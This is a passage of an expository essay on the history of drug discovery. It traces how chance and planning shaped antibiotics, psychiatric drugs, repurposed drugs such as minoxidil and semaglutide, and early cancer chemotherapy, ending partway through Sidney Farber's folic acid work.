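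In the 1890s Paul Ehrlich, who was using dyes to stain living tissue, thought of attaching a poison to a dye-like compound that could enter a microbe's cells. Dyes remained a focus of drug research for decades, according to *Why Do Antibiotics Exist?*. At the German company IG Farben, chemists made new dyes and Gerhard Domagk tested them on infected mice. In 1935 he reported that a red dye, Prontosil, worked against streptococcal infections. It was also highly effective against puerperal fever, which killed many women after childbirth.

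Later that year, researchers at the Pasteur Institute in Paris found that the body splits Prontosil and that only one colourless part, sulfanilamide, acts on bacteria. Sulfanilamide resembles a substance that bacteria use to make folate, a vitamin they need to grow, and stops them from making it. Human cells are unaffected because they get folate from food. The colour that had led chemists to the compound had nothing to do with the cure. Chemists had first made sulfanilamide in 1908, but nobody had thought to try it on an infection.

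Domagk set out to find a drug for bacterial infections and found one by testing dyes on mice, but the theory that guided his choice of compounds was largely wrong. Testing on mice was the right choice because Prontosil has almost no effect on bacteria until the body splits it, so a laboratory that tested compounds only on cultures would have rejected it. A planned search can succeed for reasons its planners do not understand, provided that the test measures the effect they want.

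### How soil screening worked

Waksman, a soil microbiologist at Rutgers University, knew that soil microbes could suppress one another, and his laboratory tested for this routinely. A researcher mixed soil with water, diluted it and spread it on a nutrient jelly, so that single microbes grew into separate colonies. The researcher picked out the actinomycete colonies, which often look dry and powdery, and moved each one to its own plate. After it had grown in a line, the researcher drew lines of test bacteria at right angles to it. If the bacteria failed to grow near the actinomycete, it was probably releasing something that stopped them.

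The laboratory then grew the promising strain in broth, extracted the active substance and compared it with known antibiotics. It also tested the substance in animals to see whether a dose could cure an infection without poisoning the animal. Many compounds failed this test. *Marine Rare Actinomycetes* lists the early finds as actinomycin in 1940, streptothricin in 1942 and streptomycin in 1944. The first two were too toxic for general use against infections. Streptomycin, from a strain that Waksman's student Albert Schatz had isolated in 1943, became the first effective antibiotic against tuberculosis.

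Waksman's group foresaw the aim, method and use of this work, but could not know which microbe would make a useful drug or what the drug's chemical structure would be. Other laboratories copied the method, and *Pandemic preparedness* credits it with several more major classes of antibiotic, such as the tetracyclines and the macrolides, which include erythromycin.

### How many strains a search needs

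The chance of finding an antibiotic by screening soil depends on how common the microbes that produce it are. *New antibiotics from bacterial natural products* (Clardy, Fischbach and Walsh, 2006) gives estimates compiled by Richard Baltz, a microbiologist who worked at the drug companies Eli Lilly and Cubist. The estimates for the three most common antibiotics come from a 1958 report by two Merck researchers on what 10,000 strains of actinomycetes would contain.

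If a fraction *f* of strains makes a given antibiotic, a search needs 1/*f* strains on average to find one producer. The chance of finding at least one among *n* strains is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

so for rare antibiotics a 95% chance takes about 3/*f* strains. The last two columns below follow from these formulas.

| Antibiotic | Strains that make it | Average search | Search for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
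| Streptothricin | 2,250 in 10,000 | 4 or 5 strains | 12 |
| Streptomycin | 125 in 10,000 | 80 | 240 |
| Tetracycline | 40 in 10,000 | 250 | 750 |
| Vancomycin | 1.5 in 100,000 | 67,000 | 200,000 |
| Erythromycin | 5 in 1 million | 200,000 | 600,000 |
| Daptomycin | 1 in 10 million | 10 million | 30 million |

A small laboratory could expect to find streptomycin within months, but finding daptomycin took roughly the whole industry's effort. The daptomycin figure is also the least certain, because it rests on one find in 10 million strains, which is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 2 million to 1 in 400 million. The calculation also assumes that strains are drawn at random, whereas real collections favour particular places and growing conditions. *History of the streptothricin antibiotics* reports that 10% to 42% of strains make streptothricin, depending on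 the collection, but that only about 4% of published *Streptomyces* genomes contain a recognisable set of genes for it.

### Why the same compounds kept turning up

Merck's figures show why the method ran into trouble. Of the 10,000 strains, 2,500 would make some antibiotic, and streptothricin, streptomycin and tetracycline would account for 2,415 of those. The remaining 85 would make all the other antibiotics. A laboratory screening enough strains to expect one vancomycin producer would also find about 15,000 strains making streptothricin, 830 making streptomycin and 270 making tetracycline. All of them would stop bacteria growing on the test plate, so the laboratory would have to work out which strains were making antibiotics that were already known.

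The early searches found the common antibiotics first, so each new one was harder to find than the last. But Baltz estimated that researchers had screened less than one part in a trillion of the earth's soil surface, and Clardy and colleagues estimated that only 1–3% of *Streptomyces* antibiotics had been discovered. They also cite a 2001 forecast by Watve and colleagues that screening at the 1995 rate would yield 15–20 new antibiotics a year for 50 years. At the historical rate of one marketed drug for every 25–50 new molecules, that would produce 20 to 40 marketed drugs. Several large companies closed their programmes soon after the forecast.

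Baltz proposed changing the test to use a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that his colleagues had engineered to carry 15 genes for resistance to the most common antibiotics. Streptothricin and other familiar compounds don't kill these bacteria, so a clear zone is much more likely to come from a new compound.

Even a rare find could fail as a drug. The microbe that makes daptomycin came from soil on Mount Ararat in Turkey, as Baltz told Pew Charitable Trusts in *Researcher Explains Challenges in Finding Novel Antibiotics*. Eli Lilly stopped developing the drug in the early 1990s because it harmed patients' muscles. Cubist licensed it and found a way to manage the problem, and the FDA approved it in 2003, nearly two decades after its discovery.

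### Seventy screens at GlaxoSmithKline

When scientists published the first complete bacterial genome in 1995, drug companies saw a way to plan the search for antibiotics by starting with targets in the bacterium. They could list its genes, choose proteins it could not live without and look for compounds that blocked them. *Drugs for bad bugs* (2007), by Payne and colleagues, describes how GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) did this over seven years.

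GSK studied more than 300 genes, looking for ones shared by many bacteria, absent from humans and essential for bacterial survival. According to *Rapid Analysis of Pharmacology for Infectious Diseases*, tests confirmed that 160 were essential, and the company chose 70 targets to screen against its compound collection. Only 16 of the screens produced hits (compounds with some activity), and five produced leads (compounds good enough to try to develop into drugs). At a workshop described in the National Research Council's *Technological Challenges in Antibiotic Discovery and Development* (2014), Karen Shaw of Cubist said that GSK had optimised two of the leads and that neither reached human trials.

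Five leads from 70 screens is a success rate of 7%. *Addressing the challenges of antibacterial discovery and development* (Vallance, 2014) put the industry average across all diseases at 80%. *Towards new business models for R&D for novel antibiotics* (Gupta and colleagues, 2011), which Payne co-wrote, combined the screening results with failure rates at later stages and estimated that one new kind of antibiotic would take 2,066 screens, compared with 24 per drug in other fields. The estimate is a projection from a handful of leads, but even a large error would leave a wide gap.

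The planners had chosen reasonable targets but struggled to find compounds that worked on whole bacteria. A compound can block a purified enzyme yet never reach that enzyme in a living cell, particularly in Gram-negative bacteria, which have two membranes and pumps that push foreign molecules out. *Antibacterial Discovery* adds that company collections contained little that resembled known antibiotics, which are often larger and more complex than the compounds chemists usually make. When a clear zone appears around a soil microbe on a plate, its antibiotic has already entered living bacteria and stopped their growth.

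The choice of targets was not the only cause, though. GSK's 70 screens included three whole-cell tests, according to So and colleagues, and Pfizer's 62 screens mixed whole-cell and enzyme tests, according to Vallance. Pfizer got four leads, a rate of 6.5%, which is almost the same as GSK's. This suggests that the compound collections were a large part of the problem whichever test a company used.

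Tests on whole cells also produce many misleading hits. Shaw described a screen of 22,000 marine samples, about 7% of which acted against microbes. Further tests eliminated 80% of those because they disrupted several processes at once, a sign of general toxicity, and other checks removed about half of the rest. That would have left roughly 150 samples, and her team judged very few compounds worth developing.

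GSK eventually developed a new kind of antibiotic. Vallance's slides date the start of one programme to 1998 and show a series of compounds with risks that included genetic damage and liver toxicity. The FDA approved the programme's fourth compound, GSK2140944, now called gepotidacin, for urinary tract infections in March 2025.

### Back to the soil

Most soil bacteria do not grow under ordinary laboratory conditions, so the classic screens never tested them. Clardy and colleagues described a small chamber that lets a microbe grow while nutrients and signals from its natural surroundings pass through the walls. It had produced no new antibiotics by 2006, but they thought it probably would. In 2015 a team including Lewis used a related device to find the antibiotic teixobactin in soil from Maine.

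In March 2025 Gerard Wright's group at McMaster University reported another new compound, lariocidin, made by bacteria in soil from a garden in Hamilton, Ontario. The group had let its cultures grow for about a year so that slow-growing species could appear. Lariocidin blocks protein production by binding to a part of the bacterial ribosome that existing drugs do not bind to, and it worked against a resistant infection in mice.

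In work published later in 2025, Sean Brady's group at Rockefeller University searched for antibiotics without growing the bacteria. They sequenced long stretches of DNA taken directly from soil, predicted which molecules some of the genes would produce, and made those molecules chemically. Two of them, erutacidin and trigintamicin, killed drug-resistant bacteria in the laboratory. Clardy and colleagues had discussed searching soil DNA for antibiotics 19 years earlier, when researchers were still putting fragments of it into laboratory bacteria to see what molecules the bacteria would make.

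## Psychiatric drugs and other uses found by watching patients

Psychiatrists in the 1940s did not know what caused mania, psychosis or depression. They also had no laboratory test for drugs against these conditions, whereas a researcher looking for an antibiotic could see on a plate whether a compound stopped bacteria from growing. Psychiatrists treated excited patients mainly with sedatives, and sometimes kept them asleep for a week at a time with barbiturates. Between 1949 and 1960 doctors found that lithium worked against mania, chlorpromazine against psychosis, iproniazid and imipramine against depression, and meprobamate and chlordiazepoxide against anxiety. Most of these drugs came from work with some other purpose.

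### Lithium and a theory about urine

John Cade, who ran a psychiatric hospital in the Australian state of Victoria, thought mania might be a kind of poisoning. *An Overview of the Effects of Lithium on Alzheimer’s Disease* explains that he supposed some normal product of the body circulated in excess during mania and ran short during melancholia. He did not know what the substance was, and Schioldann, in *Cade’s experimental animal studies*, quotes his decision to "spread the net as wide as possible" with a very crude test. He injected patients' urine into guinea pigs in a laboratory he had set up in a ward pantry, and recorded how much it took to kill them. Urine from manic patients seemed to be lethal at 0.25 mL per 30 g of body weight, compared with at least 0.75 mL for everyone else's, although *The Rise of a Legend* says this observation was mistaken.

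Cade then tested the constituents of urine one at a time. Urea killed the animals in the same way, but manic patients did not have unusual amounts of it, so he wondered whether uric acid made it more poisonous. Uric acid barely dissolves in water, so he used lithium urate, which dissolves well. *Discovery Patterns of Drugs Approved for Treating Bipolar Disorder* (López-Muñoz, D'Ocón and colleagues, 2024) reports that guinea pigs given lithium carbonate along with urea had no convulsions and all survived, and that lithium carbonate alone made them lethargic for a couple of hours. Cade later wrote, in a passage that Schioldann reprints, that they "gazed placidly back at him" when he turned them on their backs. Their lethargy may simply have been a symptom of lithium poisoning.

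After taking lithium himself, Cade gave it to ten patients with mania, six with schizophrenia and three with melancholia. *Is There Justification to Treat Neurodegenerative Disorders by Repurposing Drugs?* reports that all ten manic patients improved and the others did not. The first manic patient had been ill for five years and recovered enough to return to his old job within months. *The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology* recounts that this patient later developed lithium poisoning and died, and that Cade stopped using the drug. Danish psychiatrists studied lithium in *The Treatment of Manic Psychoses by the Administration of Lithium Salts* (Schou, Juel-Nielsen and colleagues, 1954), and randomised trials showed that it worked at safe doses. The FDA did not approve it for mania until 1970, partly because Americans had died in the late 1940s from using lithium chloride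 as a table salt substitute.

Cade was looking for the cause of mania rather than a drug, and his theory of the cause was wrong. It is less clear why he tried lithium on its own. Schioldann reports that a later scholar, Reines, could not find the reason in Cade's technical account. Cade later called the step "ordained", because he needed to know which part of lithium urate had calmed the animals.

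Using lithium for mania was not new either. According to *Lithium and Therapeutic Targeting of GSK-3*, the English physician Alfred Garrod recommended lithium in 1859 for "brain gout", which included mania, and William Hammond treated acute mania with lithium bromide in New York in 1871. Both relied on a theory that uric acid caused many diseases. Doctors largely abandoned that theory in the early 1900s. Hammond's patients are weak evidence that lithium worked, since bromide is itself a sedative.

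### Chlorpromazine, iproniazid and imipramine

Chlorpromazine belongs to a chemical family that began with dyes and later produced antihistamines such as promethazine. Chemists at the French company Rhône-Poulenc made it in 1950 while looking for a relative of promethazine with stronger effects on the brain, for use with anaesthetics. Henri Laborit, a naval surgeon, gave it to surgical patients and noticed that they stayed awake but became indifferent to their surroundings. He urged psychiatrists to try it. In 1952 Jean Delay and Pierre Deniker gave it to psychotic patients at the Sainte-Anne hospital in Paris and reported that it calmed them and eased their symptoms. Their study had no comparison group, but large placebo-controlled trials in the United States later confirmed the effect.

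Iproniazid was first a tuberculosis drug. In 1952 doctors at Sea View Hospital in New York saw that it made patients lively and sociable, and that some wanted to leave the hospital. *Role of serendipity in the discovery of classical antidepressant drugs* (López-Muñoz, D'Ocón and colleagues, 2022) lists several doctors who noticed similar effects over the next few years but did not turn them into a treatment. Jackson Smith in Texas, for example, tested iproniazid as a tranquilliser in 11 patients and saw two improve.

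Nathan Kline and his colleagues at Rockland State Hospital tested iproniazid on depressed patients who did not have tuberculosis. They had heard about the reports from hospitals and about an experiment in which iproniazid prevented another drug, reserpine, from making mice almost immobile. Kline's group gave iproniazid to 17 very withdrawn patients with schizophrenia and seven with depression, and reported in 1957 that 70% improved greatly. Within a year doctors had given it to an estimated 400,000 people with depression, although it was officially only a tuberculosis drug. It left the American market in 1961 after reports of jaundice and kidney damage.

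The Swiss company Geigy had a stock of compounds that had failed as antihistamines and sleeping pills. After chlorpromazine's success, Geigy hoped that some of them would also treat psychosis. The psychiatrist Roland Kuhn tried one of them, imipramine, on his patients in 1956. It did little for those with schizophrenia and agitated some of them, but three patients with psychotic depression improved markedly within weeks. Kuhn gave it to 37 more depressed patients and presented the results to an audience of 12 in Zurich in 1957.

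Depression often lifts without treatment, so results from 40 patients without a comparison group could not show whether a drug worked. In 1965 Britain's Medical Research Council published a trial in which imipramine did better than a placebo over the first few weeks, but phenelzine, one of iproniazid's successors, did not. Doctors who watched patients closely had been right about imipramine, but they had relied on the same kind of evidence to become too confident about iproniazid's family of drugs.

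### Meprobamate and chlordiazepoxide

Meprobamate grew out of wartime work on penicillin. Frank Berger, a Czech-born pharmacologist working in England, was looking for a preservative that would stop bacteria from destroying penicillin. When he tested one group of candidates for toxicity, he saw that small doses relaxed the animals' muscles and left them calm but awake. One of these compounds, mephenesin, became a muscle relaxant, but its effects wore off quickly. Berger moved to the United States, where he and the chemist Bernard Ludwig sought a longer-lasting version and made meprobamate in 1950. Doctors reported that it relieved anxiety, again without proper comparison groups, and it went on sale in 1955 as Miltown.

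The drug company Roche asked the chemist Leo Sternbach to find a drug that could compete with meprobamate. Sternbach returned to compounds he had studied in Poland in the 1930s as possible dyes. He made about 40 new versions, none of which had a useful effect, and left one more on the shelf untested. In 1957 a colleague came across it while tidying the laboratory, and they sent it for testing. It relaxed and calmed mice and cats better than meprobamate did. Sternbach then found that the last step of the synthesis had rearranged the molecule into a structure he had not intended, which was why it worked when the others had failed. Psychiatrists tried it on patients, and the FDA approved it in 1960 as Librium.

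### How accidental were they?

The people closest to these discoveries disagreed about how large a part chance played in them. *The role of serendipity in the discovery of the clinical effects* (López-Muñoz, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) collects some of the contradictions. Barry Blackwell thought most, if not all, of biological psychiatry's important discoveries came from serendipity, whereas Jeste and colleagues thought none of the main treatments did. Jean Thuillier said his team had found chlorpromazine's use by chance, but his colleague Deniker credited chemistry and the idea that mental illness could be treated medically. Irvin Cohen, one of the first psychiatrists to test chlordiazepoxide, denied that serendipity had produced it, but Elliot Valenstein said it had played a large part.

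López-Muñoz and colleagues tried to settle such arguments with a fixed definition. They call a discovery serendipitous if the researchers neither expected nor sought it, even if systematic work led to it. They apply this definition to two findings for each drug: an initial one, often in laboratory animals, and a later one about its value to patients.

| Pattern | Was the initial finding serendipitous? | Was the later finding serendipitous? | Examples |
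|---|---|---|---|
| I | Yes | Yes | Valproate |
| II | Yes | No | Lithium, chlorpromazine, iproniazid, imipramine, meprobamate |
| III | No | Yes | Phenobarbital, lamotrigine, ketamine |
| IV | No | No | Chlordiazepoxide, haloperidol, fluoxetine |

Valproate's uses in epilepsy and mania were both discovered by accident. In 1963 Georges Carraz was testing compounds against seizures and used valproic acid to dissolve them. Every solution worked because valproic acid was the active ingredient. Doctors who gave related drugs to people with epilepsy noticed that the patients' moods also improved, which led to valproate's use in mania. Phenobarbital was developed as a sleeping drug. In 1912 Alfred Hauptmann was a young doctor whose epileptic patients' seizures kept him awake. He gave them phenobarbital so that he and they could sleep, and found that they had fewer seizures even during the day.

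López-Muñoz, D'Ocón and colleagues (2025) applied the scheme to newer antidepressants in *Did Serendipity Contribute to the Discovery of New Antidepressant Drugs?* and put 18 of 20 in pattern IV. One exception was moclobemide, which Roche made in 1972 to lower blood fats. It failed at that, but in rats it blocked monoamine oxidase, the enzyme that iproniazid acts on. The other was esketamine, a form of the anaesthetic ketamine. The study traces its use in depression to people who took ketamine recreationally and found that their mood improved. The first controlled trial, in 2000, also had a basis in laboratory work, since researchers had reported ten years earlier that drugs with a similar action worked like antidepressants in mice.

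The 2022 study put 22 of the 25 older antidepressants in pattern IV and the other three in pattern II. Across both studies, 40 of 45 drugs involved no serendipity, five were mixed and none was purely serendipitous. But the 40 include many close relatives of imipramine and iproniazid. Chance helped start both original antidepressant families, and planned work then added to them, so the share that involved chance again depends on whether one counts drugs or families.

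The line between patterns II and III is also hard to follow. Iproniazid was a planned tuberculosis drug, and its effect on patients' mood came as a surprise. Phenobarbital, lamotrigine and ketamine followed the same sequence, yet all three are in pattern III. López-Muñoz and colleagues put iproniazid in pattern II because they count the surprise as the initial finding and the deliberate trials as the later one. But doctors also ran deliberate trials of ketamine after the surprise finding. Moving a drug between these two patterns would not change the number of mixed cases. The rarity of purely serendipitous discoveries is less informative than it sounds, because a drug needs two accidents to qualify and the first usually prompts a planned study.

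Chlordiazepoxide's place in the table is the most surprising, because Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues treated it as an accident, and as the parent of one of the largest drug families on their list. It is in pattern IV here because Roche was looking for a tranquilliser and found one. Both descriptions are accurate. Roche foresaw the drug's use, but the molecule came from a reaction that did not go as planned, and it sat in a bottle that the laboratory might have thrown away.

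López-Muñoz and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on discoverers' own papers and memoirs, in which the discoverers may make their work look more planned, or luckier, than it was. Kuhn, for example, granted that chance had "something to do with" imipramine but credited himself with recognising a kind of depression that a drug could treat.

### Why the surprises came from patients

Researchers in the 1950s could see when a compound made an animal sleepy or relaxed, and lithium, meprobamate and chlordiazepoxide first attracted attention this way. But they could not learn from animals whether a drug made people feel less hopeless or stopped them hearing voices. They needed somebody who saw the same patients every day to notice those effects.

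Once the first drugs existed, researchers used them to develop laboratory tests. They found that imipramine stops nerve cells from taking back the chemical messengers noradrenaline and serotonin, and concluded that depression might involve a shortage of these. In the early 1970s a team at Eli Lilly looked for a compound that would block the uptake of serotonin alone, hoping to avoid the older drugs' effects on the heart. Starting from antihistamines, they made 55 compounds and measured how each affected nerve endings from rat brains. One was fluoxetine, which the FDA approved in 1987 as Prozac. The team knew in advance what kind of drug it wanted, how to look for it and what it would be used for, but the project depended on what others had learned from imipramine.

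The discovery of the antipsychotic haloperidol shows how a usable test could help researchers plan a search for a drug. Professional cyclists who took large amounts of amphetamine sometimes developed delusions and hallucinations like those of schizophrenia. Paul Janssen, who ran a Belgian drug company, reasoned that a compound that blocked amphetamine's effects in rats might treat psychosis. His chemists made hundreds of compounds, and in 1958 they found haloperidol, which was about 50 times as potent as chlorpromazine. In other histories, the discovery began slightly earlier with a surprise, when the company was looking for painkillers and noticed that one of them also calmed mice much as chlorpromazine did.

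A test based on existing drugs tends to find more drugs that work in the same way. About 30% of people with depression still do not respond to treatment, and the psychiatrist Donald Klein has partly blamed the lack of new kinds of drug on a loss of serendipity. López-Muñoz and colleagues suggest several reasons for that loss, including the focus on molecular targets, too little time to watch patients, and the reliance on blinded trials with fixed measures. *The ethics of clinical innovation in psychopharmacology* argues that Cade probably could not have introduced lithium today because he had too little animal data to justify giving it to people. Blocking such discoveries is a real drawback of modern rules, but the rules exist to prevent harm like the death of Cade's first patient. Manev (2010), in *Cardiovascular-CNS Comorbidity as a Means to Rationalize Serendipity in Drug Discovery*, considers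 luck too rare to rely on and prefers phenotypic screening.

Modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, came from a search that was only partly planned. *Making modafinil* (Scholte and Yaqub, 2025) reconstructs its history from 919 documents. In the 1970s the small French company Lafon was looking for painkillers when it found that the compound adrafinil made mice more active. Louis Lafon gave samples to a friend, the sleep researcher Michel Jouvet, who tested it on cats and then on people with narcolepsy, a disorder that makes them fall asleep during the day. Adrafinil did little for them, but the body converts it into modafinil, which worked better and eventually earned more than a billion dollars a year.

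Scholte and Yaqub call this "bounded serendipity". Lafon had not foreseen a narcolepsy drug, but its tests on mice had narrowed the options to compounds that act on the brain, and a different friend might have tried adrafinil on a different disease. Modafinil was also later approved for sleepiness in shift workers, a use nobody could have named at the start because the condition was not in the standard lists of disorders when Lafon's chemists made the compound.

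### Side effects that became uses

An obvious side effect can reveal a new use for a drug. Doctors began widely prescribing minoxidil, a blood pressure drug from the American company Upjohn, in 1979. Patients who took the tablets grew hair on their faces and arms. Upjohn tested a minoxidil solution for the scalp against a placebo, and the FDA approved it for baldness in 1988.

Pfizer designed sildenafil to block an enzyme called PDE5, expecting this to widen blood vessels and help people with high blood pressure or angina. The drug blocked PDE5 as the chemists had predicted, but the results were disappointing. Men in the early trials also reported erections, which Pfizer's researchers did not at first see as good news. Around the same time, academic researchers were showing that erections depend on a chemical signal that PDE5 breaks down, which explained the effect and made it look worth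 pursuing. Pfizer began trials for impotence in 1993, and the drug reached the market in 1998 as Viagra.

Doctors twice found new uses for thalidomide after it had caused one of the worst disasters in medicine. A German company sold it as a sedative from 1957 until 1961, when doctors realised that it caused severe birth defects. In 1964 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Jerusalem, gave it to a leprosy patient whose painful inflammation was keeping him awake. The patient slept, and within days the inflammation had cleared up. Controlled trials confirmed the effect, and in 1998 the FDA approved thalidomide for this complication of leprosy, with strict rules to prevent pregnant women from taking it.

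Thalidomide's use in multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, started with Beth Wolmer, a patient's wife. She was looking for anything that might help her husband and learned of laboratory work showing that thalidomide slows the growth of blood vessels, which tumours need. She persuaded his doctor, Bart Barlogie, to try it. It did not save her husband, but about a third of the next 84 patients responded. The company Celgene then developed a derivative, lenalidomide, which became a standard treatment.

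The theory about blood vessels led people to run the right test, but it turned out not to be the main explanation. A partly mistaken theory had also led to the tests of Domagk's dyes. In 2010 Japanese researchers showed that thalidomide binds to cereblon, part of the machinery that cells use to mark proteins for destruction. In 2014 other teams found that lenalidomide makes this machinery destroy two proteins that myeloma cells need to survive. Thalidomide also makes it destroy proteins that embryos need, which probably explains the birth defects. Drug companies now design compounds that destroy chosen proteins in this way.

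### What people foresaw about GLP-1 drugs

People sometimes describe weight loss with drugs such as semaglutide as a lucky side effect of treating diabetes. The drugs imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that makes the pancreas release insulin when blood sugar is high. Researchers came across GLP-1 in the early 1980s when they read the gene for another hormone, glucagon, and saw that it also carried instructions for other hormones. By 1987 they had shown that GLP-1 triggers insulin release, which made diabetes an obvious use. But the natural hormone lasts only minutes in the blood, so the first GLP-1 drug, exenatide, copies a longer-lasting substance that John Eng had found in the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard.

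Researchers knew that GLP-1 reduced appetite well before exenatide reached the market in 2005. In 1996 a London group reported that rats ate less when GLP-1 was injected into their brains, and in 1998 Danish researchers found that healthy volunteers ate less after an infusion of it. Novo Nordisk therefore had good reason to test its own GLP-1 drugs against obesity, but almost nobody foresaw how well they would work. People lost about 8% of their weight in the main trial of liraglutide and about 15% in the main trial of semaglutide, published in 2021.

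The benefit to the heart was less expected. From 2008 the FDA required makers of diabetes drugs to show that the drugs did not cause heart attacks, and some of the resulting trials found that GLP-1 drugs prevented them. In a 2023 trial of people who were overweight and had heart disease but not diabetes, those taking semaglutide had 20% fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Some patients also said they had lost interest in alcohol. In a 2025 randomised trial with 48 participants, low doses reduced craving and how much people drank on the days they drank, but the trial was too small and short to establish the drug as a treatment.

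### Looking for new uses on purpose

Doctors find many new uses for drugs in ordinary practice. In 2006 Harold DeMonaco and two colleagues published a study of drugs that the FDA had approved in 1998, tracing who first reported each new use over the next five years. Practising clinicians, working independently of companies and university researchers, had discovered more than half of the new uses. Some of these discoveries may not have been accidents, because a doctor may try a drug after reasoning about how it works. Some of the uses may also be ineffective, since the study counted what doctors reported rather than what later trials confirmed.

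Researchers now also search for new uses systematically. Vincent and colleagues found that screening collections of existing drugs has produced little. Using computers to match drugs with diseases, however, has had at least one clear success. In early 2020 the company BenevolentAI used its software to look for drugs that might treat Covid-19 and picked out baricitinib, an arthritis pill. Large trials showed that it reduced deaths in hospital patients, and the FDA approved it for them in 2022. In 2025 researchers at the University of Pennsylvania reported another encouraging result, though in only one patient. A man close to death from Castleman disease, a rare immune disorder, went into remission on adalimumab, an arthritis drug that their software had ranked highly.

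In 2025, a larger trial found that the GLP-1 drug exenatide did not slow Parkinson's disease, although an earlier trial had suggested that it might. In November of that year, Novo Nordisk reported that semaglutide, another GLP-1 drug, had not slowed Alzheimer's disease in two trials with nearly 4,000 participants in total. One reason for running these trials was that people who took GLP-1 drugs for diabetes seemed to develop dementia less often. A modest difference like this can arise because people who get the drug differ from those who don't. Laborit and Sheskin saw large changes within hours or days, which are much harder to explain away, but a doctor watching patients would notice almost nothing if a drug slowed a disease over several years.

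Xanomeline became a schizophrenia treatment through both observation and planning. Eli Lilly developed it in the 1990s to improve memory in Alzheimer's disease by stimulating certain receptors in the brain. In a trial published in 1997, patients taking it had fewer hallucinations and delusions and were less agitated, but many could not tolerate the nausea and vomiting, and Lilly dropped it. The company Karuna later combined it with trospium, an old bladder drug that blocks the same receptors but hardly enters the brain, so it prevents many of the side effects without cancelling the benefit. In September 2024 the FDA approved the combination as Cobenfy for schizophrenia, the first antipsychotic in decades to work in a new way. In April 2025 Bristol Myers Squibb, which now owned the drug, reported that adding it to patients' existing antipsychotics had not produced a statistically significant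 improvement.

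## Cancer drugs: from war gas to designed kinase inhibitors

Until the 1940s, doctors treated cancer with surgery and radiation and had hardly any drugs that worked. The first effective drugs came from research on poison gas and on a vitamin, and cisplatin, one of the most useful cancer drugs, came from an experiment on how electricity affects bacteria. Such origins help explain why Hargrave-Thomas and colleagues linked 35.2% of cancer drugs to chance. The leukaemia drug imatinib is the usual counterexample, because researchers first found what caused the disease and then made a compound to block it. That work took four decades, and some of the steps still surprised the researchers.

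### Mustard gas and the first patient

Edward Krumbhaar, an American army doctor, and his wife Helen examined gassed soldiers in France during the First World War. They found that mustard gas had depleted the men's bone marrow and shrunk their lymph nodes, according to *Drug Combination in Cancer Treatment*. Krumbhaar reported in 1919 that the gas also destroyed white blood cells. Some cancers consist of white blood cells that multiply out of control, but more than 20 years passed before doctors injected a related poison into a patient with such a cancer.

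Other researchers came close to finding a cancer drug in mustard gas. In 1929 Isaac Berenblum, a pathologist in Leeds, put the gas on mice to make their tumours grow faster, but it inhibited them. Doctors at Memorial Hospital in New York then tried it on 13 patients with cancers of the skin and other body surfaces. HistoryNet's *Debunking the legend that chemotherapy came from a WWII tragedy* describes this as a success, but Lichtman's *The first effective chemotherapy for cancer* says the early work was unsuccessful.

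In 1942 the American government paid Yale University to study war gases, mainly in the hope of finding an antidote. The pharmacologists Louis Goodman and Alfred Gilman worked with nitrogen mustards, close relatives of mustard gas that they could inject as liquids. The compounds damaged the bone marrow, lymph nodes and gut, where healthy cells divide constantly. Goodman and Gilman wondered whether tumours would be vulnerable too, and a colleague gave them a mouse with a transplanted lymphoma. Gilman later recalled that they could not wait for a whole group of animals. The tumour softened and shrank after two doses.

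Their first patient, a factory worker known only as J.D., had a cancer of the lymph nodes so large that he could not move his head. Yale New Haven Health's *Newly found records detail birth of chemotherapy at Yale* (2011) takes its dates from his hospital file, which had been missing for decades. He entered hospital on 25 August 1942 and had his first injection two days later. Within about a month his doctors could find no tumour, but it had returned by mid-October. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Pioneers in chemotherapy* reports that a second course helped only briefly and a third hardly at all. J.D. died on 1 December.

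The loss of white blood cells, an unwelcome surprise in 1919, had become a reason to run the experiment by 1942. Cancer treatment was a by-product of the Yale contract, but the team chose the disease and the test for good reasons and got roughly the effect they had hoped for. They did not foresee how soon it would wear off, and Gilman called the tumours' return "a great disappointment", according to MDedge's *First FDA-Approved Chemo Agent Turns 60*.

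Many histories instead begin with the German bombing of the Italian port of Bari on 2 December 1943, a year and a day after J.D. died. The bombers hit the *John Harvey*, a ship secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Stewart Alexander, an army doctor who studied the victims, noticed that the gas had stopped certain cells from dividing. HistoryNet lists textbooks and a World Health Organization monograph that trace chemotherapy to his findings.

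This version spread partly because wartime secrecy kept the Yale results out of print until 1946. In the late 1940s, Bortz and Haden wrote in *Nitrogen Mustard Therapy* that doctors had ignored the compound until Bari suggested its value. *Evolution of Cancer Pharmacological Treatments at the Turn of the Third Millennium* still describes an accidental discovery and the bombed ship. Lichtman allows that Bari may have sped up the drug's wider use. But Bari cannot have inspired the first treatment, so it is not a reason to count nitrogen mustard as a wartime accident.

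Goodman's team reported on 67 patients in 1946, and those with Hodgkin's disease responded most dramatically. The FDA approved the drug in 1949. Researchers took decades to work out that it binds to DNA and stops cells from copying their DNA.

### Farber and the vitamin that seemed to do harm

A treatment that apparently made patients worse led Sidney Farber, a pathologist at Boston Children's Hospital, to his leukaemia drug. The treatment was folic acid, a vitamin that cells need to make DNA. In the 1930s Lucy Wills, a doctor working in India, had used the yeast extract Marmite to treat an anaemia caused by a lack of the vitamin. Farber gave folic acid to children with acute leukaemia in the 1940s.

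Accounts differ on why he ran the trial. *The Evolution of Methotrexate as a Treatment for Ectopic Pregnancy* says he saw a resemblance between leukaemia and Wills's anaemia under the microscope. *Exploring the history of an unsung hero in pioneering biomedical research* traces the trial to experiments on mouse tumours at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. *Role of pH in Regulating Cancer Pyrimidine Synthesis* says he was only treating the children's anaemia. All three report that the leukaemia then seemed to speed up.

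Farber had no comparable group of untreated children, and acute leukaemia usually killed within months anyway, so he could not be sure that folic acid had made the disease worse. But diets low in the vitamin reduced the number of leukaemia cells, which also suggested that it helped the disease progress. He persuaded Yellapragada Subbarow and his colleagues at the drug company Lederle to make compounds that would block the vitamin.

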